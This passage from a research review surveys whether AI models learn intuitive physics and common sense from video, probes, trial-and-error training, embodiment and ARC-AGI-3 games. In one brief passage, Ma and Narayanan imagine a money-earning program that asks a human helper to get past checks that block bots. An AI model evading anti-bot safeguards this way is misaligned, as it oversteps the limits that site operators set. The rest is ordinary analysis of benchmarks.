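
The kind of video made a large difference. The model scored close to chance when it learned from clips of people performing single actions, such as throwing or uncovering something. It did better with clips of activities such as basketball, and best with instructional videos. The amount of instructional video hardly affected its score.

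Garrido and colleagues argue that a system can acquire intuitive physics without any built-in knowledge of objects. That seems right for the concepts V-JEPA learned. But it doesn't show whether infants are born with such knowledge, because they might acquire intuitive physics in a different way and with far less repetition.

### The harder test

IntPhys 2 uses more realistic scenes, with moving cameras, changing shadows and objects that block the view in natural ways. It covers four concepts: objects persist, don't change by themselves, move continuously and can't pass through one another. People get 96.4% right, according to its developers.

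In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked whether models do badly on IntPhys 2 because they watch the wrong kind of video. They trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, which is video from cameras worn on three children's heads, and used the surprise method to compare it with existing models. The scores are the share of correct answers.

| Model | Training video | Hours | Score |
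|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam | 472 | 0.50 |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | A few hundred | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | Instructional videos | 128 | 0.54 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet videos | 1.73 million | 0.52 |

Garrido and colleagues trained one of their models on 128 hours of video, and it scored over 70% on every concept in the original IntPhys. Whatever it learned about hidden objects in uncluttered scenes helped little in busier ones.

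All four scores are indistinguishable from guessing. The main part of IntPhys 2 has 1,012 videos, or 506 pairs, and if Su and colleagues scored all of these, chance alone gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 506) ≈ 0.044

It is tempting to conclude that the amount of video doesn't matter, since V-JEPA 2 had 13,500 times as many hours as the model that scored highest. Su and colleagues do infer that physical reasoning improves little with the size of the dataset. (They put the smaller datasets at under 0.01% of the largest. Their own figures make SAYCam about 0.03%, and only the 128-hour set falls below 0.01%.)

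The scores are evidence against the forecast that models only need more hours of video to gain common sense about objects. V-JEPA 2 has seen more than a hundred times as many hours as a child sees in early childhood, yet its scores suggest it still lacks that common sense. On the original IntPhys, where models score well above chance, increasing the instructional videos from 128 hours to 15 years also made little difference.

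But a test that every model fails can't show which is closest to passing. Video models could still improve with more data, as text models did in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where common sense hardly improved until the models had trained on a billion words. The four video models also differ in size and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

No one has yet tried the right kind of video in the right amount. SAYCam has the child's viewpoint, but it includes only a small part of what the children saw and leaves out what they felt and did. Su and colleagues suspect that the lack of feeling and action is the important omission, because children can compare how they move with how the view changes. Their experiment doesn't test this idea, since none of the four models received information about movement.

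The measure of surprise may also be partly to blame. When the researchers plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of videos, the possible and impossible versions gave nearly the same curves. With curves that close, the average over a whole video depends heavily on noise, and a model's surprise could have risen at the impossible moment without raising the average enough to count.

### Training a classifier to read the answer

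If surprise is a poor measure of what a model knows, a better measure might reveal more knowledge in the same models. Several studies in 2026 looked for it with probes, small classifiers like those Kachaev and colleagues trained to read correct answers from the internal activity of robot models.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) probed three video generators in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a video appears. To see how a generator represents an existing video, the researchers ran the process backward, from the video to noise, and recorded the internal activity along the way. They trained probes on 60% of the videos in a test and scored the probes on the rest.

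On IntPhys and InfLevel together, the probes for the best generator, WAN, labeled 81% of videos correctly, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes on the compressed video that the generators take as input got only 50% right, so the information must arise inside the generator. The result also depends on the number of backward steps. With 20 instead of 100, the generator could still rebuild the video fairly well, but accuracy on one set of videos fell from 82% to 57%.

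Every model that Esmati and colleagues probed scored between about 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2, depending on the concept. These results are better than the surprise scores but still far below human scores.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule. IntPhys 2 groups its videos into scenes of four, two possible and two impossible. The probe gives each video a plausibility score, and a scene counts as correct only if both possible videos score higher than both impossible ones. Random ranking would get about 17% of scenes right. The best result was 73.9%, for VideoMAE with a probe that could follow changes over time.

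That 73.9% comes from only 51 scenes, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way. It is still the strongest evidence that video models hold usable information about the events in IntPhys 2. A probe that ranks all four videos correctly in 73.9% of scenes must also correctly judge at least 73.9% of the individual comparisons between a possible and an impossible video.

### Scores that don't belong on one scale

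The table sets out how four studies arrived at their scores on IntPhys 2. Its last row covers multimodal models that answer in words.

| Study | Source of the answer | What counts as correct | Guessing (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Surprise, with no training on the test | The impossible video in a pair causes more surprise | 50 | 50–54 |
| Esmati and colleagues | A simple probe trained on part of the test | The label on a single video | 50 | 55–68 |
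| Punzo and colleagues | A larger probe trained on part of the test | Both possible videos outrank both impossible ones | 17 | 73.9 (best) |
| Zhao and colleagues | A written answer | The label on a single video | 50 | 49–52 |

Most of the difference between 50% and 74% in the last column comes from how the researchers extracted and marked the answers, since the 2026 studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier. None of the rows is directly comparable with the human score of 96.4%, because people answered without first studying hundreds of labeled examples through someone else's visual system. Punzo and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores with published ones.

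Another of their results shows how much a model's score depends on the way it is tested. They assembled 4,943 pairs of videos, nearly all from GRASP and InfLevel, and trained probes on some of them. A probe using V-JEPA labeled both videos correctly in 95.0% of the pairs it hadn't seen. When measured by surprise, V-JEPA had scored only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, even though it had the easier task of choosing between the two videos in a pair.

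One explanation is that V-JEPA contains knowledge that its prediction error doesn't reveal. Another is that the probe learned what impossible videos look like in those particular tests. Punzo and colleagues made sure that no video or event appeared in both the training and test sets, but the videos still come from a few setups. Both explanations are probably partly true. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model would use it to decide anything.

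Results from trained probes weaken the case for predicting representations instead of pixels. V-JEPA was well ahead of VideoMAE on the easier tests by the surprise measure, but VideoMAE did at least as well on IntPhys 2 with trained probes. On the easier tests, Esmati and colleagues' probes recovered more information from generators than from V-JEPA 2. The evidence on generators is mixed, however, because LTX-Video, the one that Punzo and colleagues tested, came last with their most powerful probe.

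### The same score with different mistakes

A probed video model has nearly reached the human baseline on one test, Physion. In this test, people watch about the first 1.5 seconds of a simulated event, such as a row of dominoes starting to fall, and predict whether two marked objects will touch. About 100 people judged each of the 1,200 videos, and they were right 74.2% of the time.

In September 2026, Li, Zheng and colleagues reported in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* that V-JEPA 2 reached 73.2% accuracy. They had trained eight probes on about 8,000 similar videos, each from a different random starting point. To see whether the model and people got the same videos right, they compared the probes' majority answer with the people's and found that the two differed on 26.4% of the videos. The majority answers of two random halves of the people differed on only 4.8%.

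The contrast is a little unfair to the model. A majority of about 50 people smooths out individual quirks, so two single people would disagree much more often than 4.8%. And if two respondents with these accuracies made completely unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on about 39% of the videos:

0.732 × 0.258 + 0.268 × 0.742 ≈ 0.39

V-JEPA 2 therefore shares some of its difficulties with people. But the differences between kinds of event are too large to be accidental.

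| Event | V-JEPA 2 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linked objects | 75.6 | 63.8 |
| Containers | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| Collisions | 83.8 | 80.3 |
| Falling objects | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| Dominoes | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| Rolling and sliding | 75.9 | 87.7 |

The model did better than people where the arrangement of the objects gives a good clue to the outcome, and worse on dominoes, where the viewer has to follow a chain of causes. Some of the rolling videos depend on small details of the graphics, so the rolling results are less reliable. Li and colleagues think people roughly simulate what will happen next, while the model relies more on visual regularities. In the few videos where the objects were already touching when the picture stopped, the model and the people disagreed 10.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% in the rest.

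That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a video that already shows the answer is easier for everyone, whatever their method. The researchers also found that features of the unseen outcome predicted disagreement better than visible features did, but the outcome features are tied to the correct answer by design.

A model can close the gap with people on one test using a method that fails on others, which matters for forecasting. On Physion++, which varies properties that a viewer can't see directly, such as mass and friction, V-JEPA 2 was right about 70% of the time, but its disagreement with people rose to 50.1%. The human baseline on Physion is also low for a test of common sense. People miss a quarter of the answers, so the test measures how well they estimate trajectories at least as much as what they all know about objects.

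### Do video generators respect physics?

Companies promote some video generators as world models, which predict how a situation will change, often in response to an action. A good one would have to keep track of a ball while it is hidden and correctly predict how fast a ball falls. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Cosmos, a family of models that the chip company Nvidia trained on over 100 million video clips.

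They gave each model the opening of a video, let it generate the rest, and compared the outlines of the objects with their outlines in the correct version:

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

One version of the first Cosmos model averaged an overlap of 0.45 (1 is perfect) over 33 frames but only 0.26 over 121, because mistakes build up as the video goes on. Larger models were not reliably better. In the second generation, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.27, while the 2-billion-parameter model averaged 0.32.

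These figures understate the generators' common sense. A ball that bounces a little too early soon stops overlapping with the correct ball, even though a viewer might notice nothing wrong. Still, when 50 people rated the quality of the motion, their ratings correlated well with the overlap scores, at 0.85.

WorldBench also measures physical constants from the generated videos. To check the method, Upadhyay and colleagues measured the acceleration of falling objects in real recordings and got 9.78 meters per second squared, close to the true 9.81. In the generated videos, thrown balls followed convincing curves but didn't accelerate correctly. Such errors matter for training robots on generated video, but they matter less for common sense, because people manage well without knowing how fast things fall.

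Video generators may encode more physics than their videos show. Esmati and colleagues trained probes to read a thrown ball's starting position and speed from the generators' internal activity. The probes estimated position almost perfectly and speed nearly as well. If the generators already have this information, using it better could improve their videos without more training footage.

*PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The system learned from unlabeled video a vocabulary of 25,000 symbols for describing how a scene changes from one moment to the next. Given a picture and an intended action, a model that handles both images and text predicts the coming changes as a string of these symbols, and a generator turns the string into video. As in V-JEPA, the model predicts an abstract description rather than the details of appearance.

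PhiZero's generator is a 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2. The table shows what the new method added to the generator's score on Physics-IQ Verified, which measures how closely a generated video matches the real outcome.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters | 21.2 |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 26.5 |
| Wan2.2, 14 billion parameters | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Super (Nvidia) | 39.5 |
| PhiZero | 41.2 |

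Nearly tripling the size of Wan2.2 added 11 points, while building PhiZero around the smaller version added 20. PhiZero's main training stage used about 10,000 hours of carefully filtered video, compared with 1.7 million for V-JEPA 2. However, PhiZero's developers reported these scores themselves. Its planning component also began as a model that had already learned a great deal from text and pictures, and that knowledge may have contributed as much to the improvement as the new symbols did.

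### What multimodal models say they see

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Priors to Perception*, tested whether chat models that can view video report what a video shows or what usually happens. They made pairs of short videos in which one follows the expected course and the other doesn't. The unexpected event is either impossible, such as a campfire burning underwater, or merely unusual, such as a ball that rolls past a row of dominoes without touching them.

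A model gets credit only if it judges both videos in a pair correctly, so always giving the expected answer scores zero and guessing scores 25%. GPT-4o scored 31.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.7%. When dominoes fell without being touched, GPT-4o explained that the ball had passed its energy to them. When the ball missed and the dominoes stayed up, it described them falling. Both models are old, so these scores are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026.

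InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, was right about 98.8% of the expected videos and 13.1% of the unexpected ones. It correctly described what happened in only 9 of the 127 impossible videos, and in 6 of those 9 it still classified the event as possible.

Zhao and colleagues then trained InternVL2.5 on 660 of their pairs, teaching it to describe the scene before explaining or judging it. Its score on their test rose from 13.1% to 45.8%. On IntPhys 2, InternVL2.5 improved only from 50.2% to 51.1%, and a second model, VideoLLaMA3, only from 49.0% to 52.3%.

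Before the training, InternVL2.5 called almost every video in IntPhys 2 possible, including 93% of the impossible ones. Afterward, it called 57% of the impossible videos impossible, but also 55% of the possible ones. Its score on the selectivity measure from the car wash studies, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.004 to 0.02. The training made the model much more likely to call any video impossible, but barely better at telling impossible videos from possible ones.

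### Does adding images help a language model?

Evidence that pictures fill gaps left by text is weak so far, though they should help somewhat if text leaves out what everyone can see. The version of Qwen3 that takes images matched people's judgments about sensory words less closely than the text-only version did. In the BabyLM Challenge, the baseline model given images scored hardly any better on world knowledge than the text-only one.

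The models in both comparisons differ in more than their access to images, so neither comparison isolates the effect of images. Further training on images can also damage what a model learned from text, which might explain the drop for Qwen3. The questions in both tests are in words, the format in which a text-only model has had the most practice.

The order of training may matter too. Garrido and colleagues point out that multimodal language models learn mainly from text and add video later, and that they are trained to produce words about a video without having to predict what comes next in it. A model can do well at that task by recognizing the objects and recalling what people usually write about them.

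A small trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this happens. They trained VideoLLaMA3 on questions and answers about physics, then showed it the video of the ball that misses the dominoes. The model used correct physical concepts to give a more elaborate account of a collision that never happened. Yet when they showed it a single frame and asked about the objects' positions, it correctly reported the gap between the ball and the dominoes.

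## What do interaction and a body add?

Acting can teach a learner what causes what, which watching alone sometimes can't, but there is little evidence so far that acting gives AI models better common sense. In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026), Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues found that a model that learned to stack blocks by trial and error did no better overall than one that copied correct moves. But in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar computer games in fewer moves than people typically needed.

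### Two light switches

Su and colleagues suspected that video models fail hard tests of physics partly because they only watch. To see why that could matter, suppose a camera records someone who always flips two kitchen light switches together. The light is on when both are up and off when both are down. Four explanations fit: the left switch controls the light, the right one does, either is enough, or both have to be up. More video of the same routine would rule out none of them, because the switches never move separately. A learner that can reach the switches could find the right explanation in two trials, by turning on each switch alone.

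| Left switch up alone | Right switch up alone | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | Light off | The left switch controls the light |
| Light off | Light on | The right switch controls the light |
| Light on | Light on | Either switch is enough |
| Light off | Light off | Both switches have to be up |

A learner can see which events go together by watching, and can find out which of them matters by changing one thing and leaving the rest alone. A learner that only watches can still use other people's experiments if its recordings happen to include them. Real recordings are varied, since most people flip light switches one at a time, toddlers play with them, and electricians write about wiring.

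A learner that only watches also has to work out why people acted when they did. On a showery day, umbrellas go up just before the pavement gets wet, because people open them at the first drops. Someone who knew nothing about rain might conclude that umbrellas wet the pavement. A learner that opened umbrellas at random times would soon find that opening them doesn't make the pavement wet.

Acting should therefore help most where recordings rarely show the right experiment, or show it without the result, such as how heavy a full pan feels or how much a stuck lid resists. It should help less with facts that people have already discovered and written about, such as the need to bring a car to a car wash.

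### Systems A, B and M

A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, watch another child play with it or follow a parent's instructions. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose an AI design that could also switch between ways of learning. System A learns from observation, System B learns from action, and System M selects which of the two to use and what data they receive.

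System A corresponds to how infants come to expect that objects don't vanish. Examples in AI are V-JEPA and the pretraining of language models. This kind of learning works well with huge datasets and produces descriptions useful for many tasks, but it can't choose what to look at next and has trouble telling causes from coincidences.

System B corresponds to how children learn to walk. They roll, crawl and wobble before they walk, and at first they don't copy how adults move. The AI equivalent is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for how well they turn out. It adjusts its way of choosing actions to maximize the expected value of

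*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward at the first step, *r*₁ at the next, and so on, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. System B can discover solutions nobody has recorded, but it often needs a vast number of attempts. It also needs a suitable reward, and everyday life rarely supplies one as a number.

The two systems can help each other. If System A can predict what an action will do, System B can reject bad actions without trying them. System B can also collect better data for System A, for example by turning the head toward something surprising.

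System M monitors signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty to determine when to explore, plan or replay memories. Dupoux and colleagues suggest fixing its rules in advance, as evolution might have done in animals.

At present, engineers do System M's work. They collect the data, choose when a model should learn from text and when from rewards, and check the results. A released model can't do these tasks itself, so its parameters stay fixed until the engineers train it again. Dupoux and colleagues conclude that deployed models "learn essentially *nothing*". They think this makes models unreliable, because situations keep arising that the training data didn't include.

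Some researchers name three main obstacles to building AI systems that learn from both observation and action. The two kinds of learning were developed in separate fields, and their methods are hard to combine. People outside the system control its learning, rather than the system itself. And no one has an effective way to build observation, action and control of learning together on a large scale, since each depends on the others to work properly.

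Their suggested solution to the last problem imitates evolution. A program would create many learners with different starting designs, let each one live and learn in a simulated world, and use the most successful to improve the next designs. But each simulated lifetime would provide only one data point about a design, so the process could take millions of lifetimes. The simulators would have to be realistic and run much faster than real time. Systems that learn freely after release would also be harder to control.

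For these reasons, Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous learning across many subjects is "probably decades away". They give no calculation for this estimate, and their goal is broader than common sense. Because people share most of their common sense, a model could in principle acquire it before release, without learning anything afterward. The models that came close to the human raters on CORE-100, the paired test of hidden obstacles, all had fixed parameters.

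### The era of experience

A year earlier, Silver and Sutton (2025) were much more optimistic, arguing in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that existing technology, with suitable algorithms, was already a strong enough basis for AI agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Such agents would keep learning over months or years, whereas current chatbots usually carry little from one conversation to the next. They would also operate computers, sensors and machines, and use world models to plan.

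AlphaProof, a system that proves mathematical theorems, is an example of learning through interaction. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with a program checking each step. This gave it about a thousand times as much data without any new human writing.

Everyday life has no such checking program. Silver and Sutton propose using measured consequences as rewards, such as a user's resting heart rate for fitness advice or the user's opinion of a cake after eating it. Today, people usually judge a model's answer before anyone has acted on it. They might approve advice to walk to a car wash 50 meters away, but a user who followed it would arrive without the car and see that the advice was bad. Rewards based on consequences could teach models to use facts they already have.

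However, consequences are slow to collect and can be hard to interpret. If a user's heart rate falls, the exercise plan may have worked or the user may have given up coffee. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems mastered many games but never progressed to open-ended problems in the real world.

The two proposals differ partly because Silver and Sutton want agents that surpass people in areas where results can be measured, while Dupoux and colleagues want machines that learn as flexibly as children. Silver and Sutton's agents could become very good at mathematics or chemistry without gaining much common sense.

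### Is a body necessary?

In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that an intelligent agent doesn't need a body. They define intelligence as having goals, predicting, understanding causes and learning from experience. They say language models already predict well without grounding, but the other abilities require an environment that has consistent rules and responds to the agent's actions. That environment can be digital. They imagine a program that has to earn a certain sum on the internet. It could sell software repairs, track which work pays best and ask a human helper to get past checks that block bots.

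The light switch example supports part of this argument. A program connected to a smart lighting system could run both trials without an arm, because it only needs to control the switches and detect whether the light is on.

The argument is weaker when applied to common sense. Ma and Narayanan grant that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that an agent can be intelligent without it. Common sense, however, includes physical intuition. A program that earns money online but can't predict whether a shelf will hold a television lacks something almost every adult has. Ma and Narayanan also concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment, since a digital world as rich as the real one would be hard to build.

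The case for a body is strongest for knowledge of weight, force and balance, and the word ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues collected are consistent with that case. But Kachaev and colleagues' tests of robot models show that controlling a body doesn't guarantee common sense.

### Learning to stack blocks

To measure what acting adds, researchers need two learners that receive the same data and differ only in whether they act. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues came close to this comparison. They trained Qwen3-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model that takes pictures and text as input, on simulated towers of two to four blocks. Each version learned one task from 10,000 pictures, such as judging whether a tower was stable or estimating how far to move a misplaced block.

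The non-interactive version was shown the correct answer for each picture. The interactive version produced 16 answers for each picture and received a reward for each. In the tasks that involved moving a block, an answer that left the tower standing earned

reward = 20 × *e*^(−*d*²)

where *d* is the distance from the best position. A perfect answer earned 20 and one that was off by one unit earned about 7.4. Answers that left the tower unstable earned zero or less.

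The table shows some of the average scores. The maximum is 1 for judging stability and 20 for the other tasks.

| Trained to | Tested on | Trial and error | Shown answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge stability | The same task | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Center the top block | The same task | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Lift a block onto the tower | The same task | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Center the top block | Judging stability | 0.79 | 0.62 |
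| Judge stability | Centering the top block | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Lift a block onto the tower | Centering the top block | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Lift a block onto the tower | Moving that block sideways only | 5.4 | 19.3 |

Both versions did very well on the task they had practiced, but neither reliably transferred what it had learned to related tasks. After learning to center a block, the trial-and-error model was better than the other at judging stability, but it did worse in several other cases. Some low scores reflect the format of the answers. In the last row, the trial-and-error model often gave two numbers when the task called for one, and its average rises to 12.8 if only valid answers count.

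The researchers could also read a tower's stability from the models' internal activity, even though the models often couldn't use that information in a new task.

This is good evidence that trial and error doesn't automatically produce a general understanding of physics. But the model's interaction with the blocks was very limited. It saw one picture, gave an answer and received a number, and it never saw the tower fall. A child who puts a block too far to the left sees which way it tips and can try again.

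The two versions also received different amounts of information. The interactive model made 160,000 attempts and received only a score for each, while the other was shown the right answer each time, which gives more information than a score. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Chu and colleagues in which reinforcement learning did generalize better than copying, on arithmetic and simple navigation. A fairer test of the causal argument would let a model take several actions in a row and observe the result of each.

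### Does training for robots make larger models better?

*RynnBrain 1.1* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from training designed for robots. RynnBrain is a family of models from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, with 2, 9 and 122 billion parameters. The developers further trained Qwen3.5 models of these sizes on pictures and video labelled with objects, positions, paths and places to grip. They then compared each model with the Qwen3.5 model it came from.

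On what the developers call reasoning-intensive tasks, RynnBrain's score rose by 38.6% between the smallest and largest models, while Qwen3.5's fell by 39.2%. These relative changes match the average scores on only two tests of spatial reasoning, MMSI and MindCube, where RynnBrain rose from 51.1 to 70.8 and Qwen3.5 fell from 32.9 to 20.0. The table also lists two other tests, VSI-Bench, which uses video, and ERQA, which concerns robots.

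| Test | RynnBrain 2B | 9B | 122B | Qwen3.5 2B | 9B | 122B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSI | 40.5 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 9.2 |
| MindCube | 61.7 | 86.9 | 89.6 | 37.5 | 33.1 | 30.8 |
| VSI-Bench | 72.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 44.1 | 61.0 | 66.6 |
| ERQA | 42.3 | 47.5 | 54.3 | 33.0 | 41.5 | 62.0 |

The developers' conclusion that larger models need embodied training to get better at this kind of reasoning is too strong, because Qwen3.5 improved steadily with size on VSI-Bench and ERQA, and its largest version beat RynnBrain on ERQA. The largest version's score of 9.2 on MMSI is also suspiciously low, since guessing among four options per question would give 25. The larger Qwen models may have given answers in a form the scoring program didn't accept. The developers ran these tests themselves, so it would be especially useful for others to repeat them independently.

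During this training, RynnBrain also learned without acting, by predicting labels for data that people, robots and simulators had already produced. This makes it an example of System A. The results suggest that a model can learn a lot about space from labels for positions and movements, but they don't show that it has to move anything to do so.

The developers then trained versions of both models to control robots. Both versions again learned by copying, this time from the same demonstrations by human operators. On three tasks, including pouring wine, the RynnBrain version succeeded in 52 of 60 trials and the Qwen version in 36. The difference is 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15, so the advantage is probably not due to chance.

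### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test in which a model has to act to learn. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet, built it from simple games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares and has up to five keys, an undo action and a way to select a square. It has to discover what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

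The designers tried to make the games depend only on basic ideas that people share, such as that objects persist, things can fall or bounce, and some objects pursue goals. They excluded words, numbers, recognizable pictures of things like keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also ran programs that pressed keys at random for a million steps, to check that a player couldn't pass the first level by luck.

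The score depends on the number of moves. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the model made, a model that needs more moves than the baseline earns

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

A model that takes 40 moves where the baseline is 20 gets 25% of the credit (*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, 2026). Later levels count for more. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for official testing and 55 private games for competitions.

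The human baseline is the median number of moves among people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would score 100%.

### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

In March 2026, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a provider adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to a game and determines what it can remember between moves. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long records so that the model can keep using them.

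| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies and over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Two memory settings, preserving reasoning and condensing long records, had already tripled OpenAI's scores, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026).

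With the provider adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This was a surprise, because ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they could solve a game. But Astra was much more expensive. Its 62.7% score cost about $26,000, or roughly $470 for each of the 55 games, while human participants received about $13 per game before bonuses.

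The jump may be partly due to practice on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the tests' code for colors in its reasoning without having been given it. To make such practice harder with ARC-AGI-3, the designers kept most of the games private and required each to differ substantially from the others. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since developers can still make their own games in the same format.

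### Learning that ends with the game

Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games from its own actions while its parameters stayed fixed, which complicates the claim that deployed models learn nothing. It kept compact notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" and used them to plan its next moves. The better harness raised its score without changing the model, so the apparent inability to learn was partly due to poor memory.

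This learning doesn't change the model. Unless someone saves the notes and gives them back, Astra will start the same game from nothing the next day. A household robot could write down where the family keeps the broom or which chair is broken. Notes would be less useful for skills that people find hard to put into words, such as knowing how hard to press when scrubbing a pan.

Researchers are working on models that keep updating themselves after release. Dupoux and colleagues consider these methods small changes to systems that remain rigid compared with children, who learn a whole language as they go. Lasting updates would matter most for new products, changing customs and the habits of a particular household, and less for knowledge that nearly all adults already share.

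### Do abstract games test common sense?

ARC-AGI-3 tests part of what common sense requires. A player has to use basic ideas about objects in an unfamiliar situation, notice what its actions change and revise its plans when something unexpected happens. A person does much the same when using a shower with two unmarked taps for the first time.

But the games deliberately leave out most everyday knowledge. A player doesn't need to know that glass breaks, that guests get embarrassed or that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. ARC Prize also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. The player sees the whole situation as a grid, nothing changes while it thinks, and no one gets hurt when it makes a mistake.

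Test results suggest that AI systems can answer written questions about everyday situations almost as well as people do without being good at interactive games. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about four points of the human baseline on SimpleBench, a test made up of such questions. A month later, the best AI systems scored below 1% on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

It is harder to say whether the skill helps. Models that gave bad advice about car washes mostly had the relevant facts but failed to check whether the plan would work. An agent that has learned to test its assumptions in games might also check them in conversation, or it might do so only in games with a grid and a set of keys. Running CORE-100 on GPT-6 Astra would test this directly.

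## How fast could robots and simulators supply the missing experience?

Companies are collecting data on physical action much faster than they did in 2025, mainly by recording people instead of robots. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had trained a robot model on more than a million hours of video of people working with their hands. By comparison, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. After further training on robot data, the model scored 53% on 14 manual tasks that the company chose and graded itself, according to the newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*.

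### Where the recordings come from

To learn how to act, a robot needs recordings of movements as well as the scene. In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while the robot records its camera images and the position of each joint. Robots that already do paid work can record the same things. People can also do a task themselves while using a gripper that tracks its own position or wearing a head camera. Head cameras record egocentric video, which is video from the wearer's viewpoint, and software then estimates where the hands were.

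The table lists some large collections. *OpenWAM* (2026) gives the hours for two public robot collections and a simulated one. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) released 50,000 hours of first-person video for anyone to use in *Open-HumanWAM*. The other figures come from the companies themselves.

| Collection | Recorded with | Hours | Company's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | Many kinds of robot | 1,900 | No |
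| AgiBot World Beta | Robots | 3,000 | No |
| JD | Robots | Over 8,000 | Yes |
| Ambi Robotics | Package-sorting robots at work | About 190,000 | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Hand-held grippers | Over 100,000 | Yes |
| Generalist | Pincers that people wear | About 500,000 | Yes |
| Open-HumanWAM | Egocentric cameras | 50,000 | No |
| JD | Egocentric cameras | Over 53,000 | Yes |
| Dyna Robotics | Egocentric cameras | Over 1 million | Yes |
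| InternData-A1 | A simulator | 7,400 | No |

Generalist's data collection is the easiest to track. In November 2025, the company claimed 270,000 hours in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Five months later, when it released a new model, it put the total at half a million. That is about 46,000 new hours a month, or roughly what 270 people could record working full time. If the collection kept growing by the same factor every five months, it would more than quadruple in a year.

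Recordings from general-purpose robots have grown much less. In August 2025, the largest collection from teleoperated robots held about 9,000 hours of data. A year later, JD had over 8,000 hours from robots and Xiaomi over 10,000. Recording with a robot requires expensive hardware and an operator, while a person needs only a camera.

### The 100,000-year data gap

The estimate of one year of robot data comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley (Goldberg, 2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train large models that handle text and images. People and robots had taken just under a year to record the one year of robot data, so matching the text and image data at that pace would take about 100,000 years.

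The estimate of reading time is reasonable. Someone who read Llama 3's 11 trillion words at 250 words a minute, without ever stopping, would finish in about 84,000 years. The other assumptions are weaker. The comparison treats an hour of moving as worth an hour of reading, supposes that robots need as many hours as language models do, and holds the pace of collection fixed. If the amount collected each year doubled annually instead, the total after *n* years would be 2ⁿ − 1 years of data:

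2ⁿ − 1 = 100,000, so *n* ≈ 16.6

Goldberg also expects the pace to change. He thinks general-purpose robots will come eventually, and he uses the gap to argue about how to develop them.

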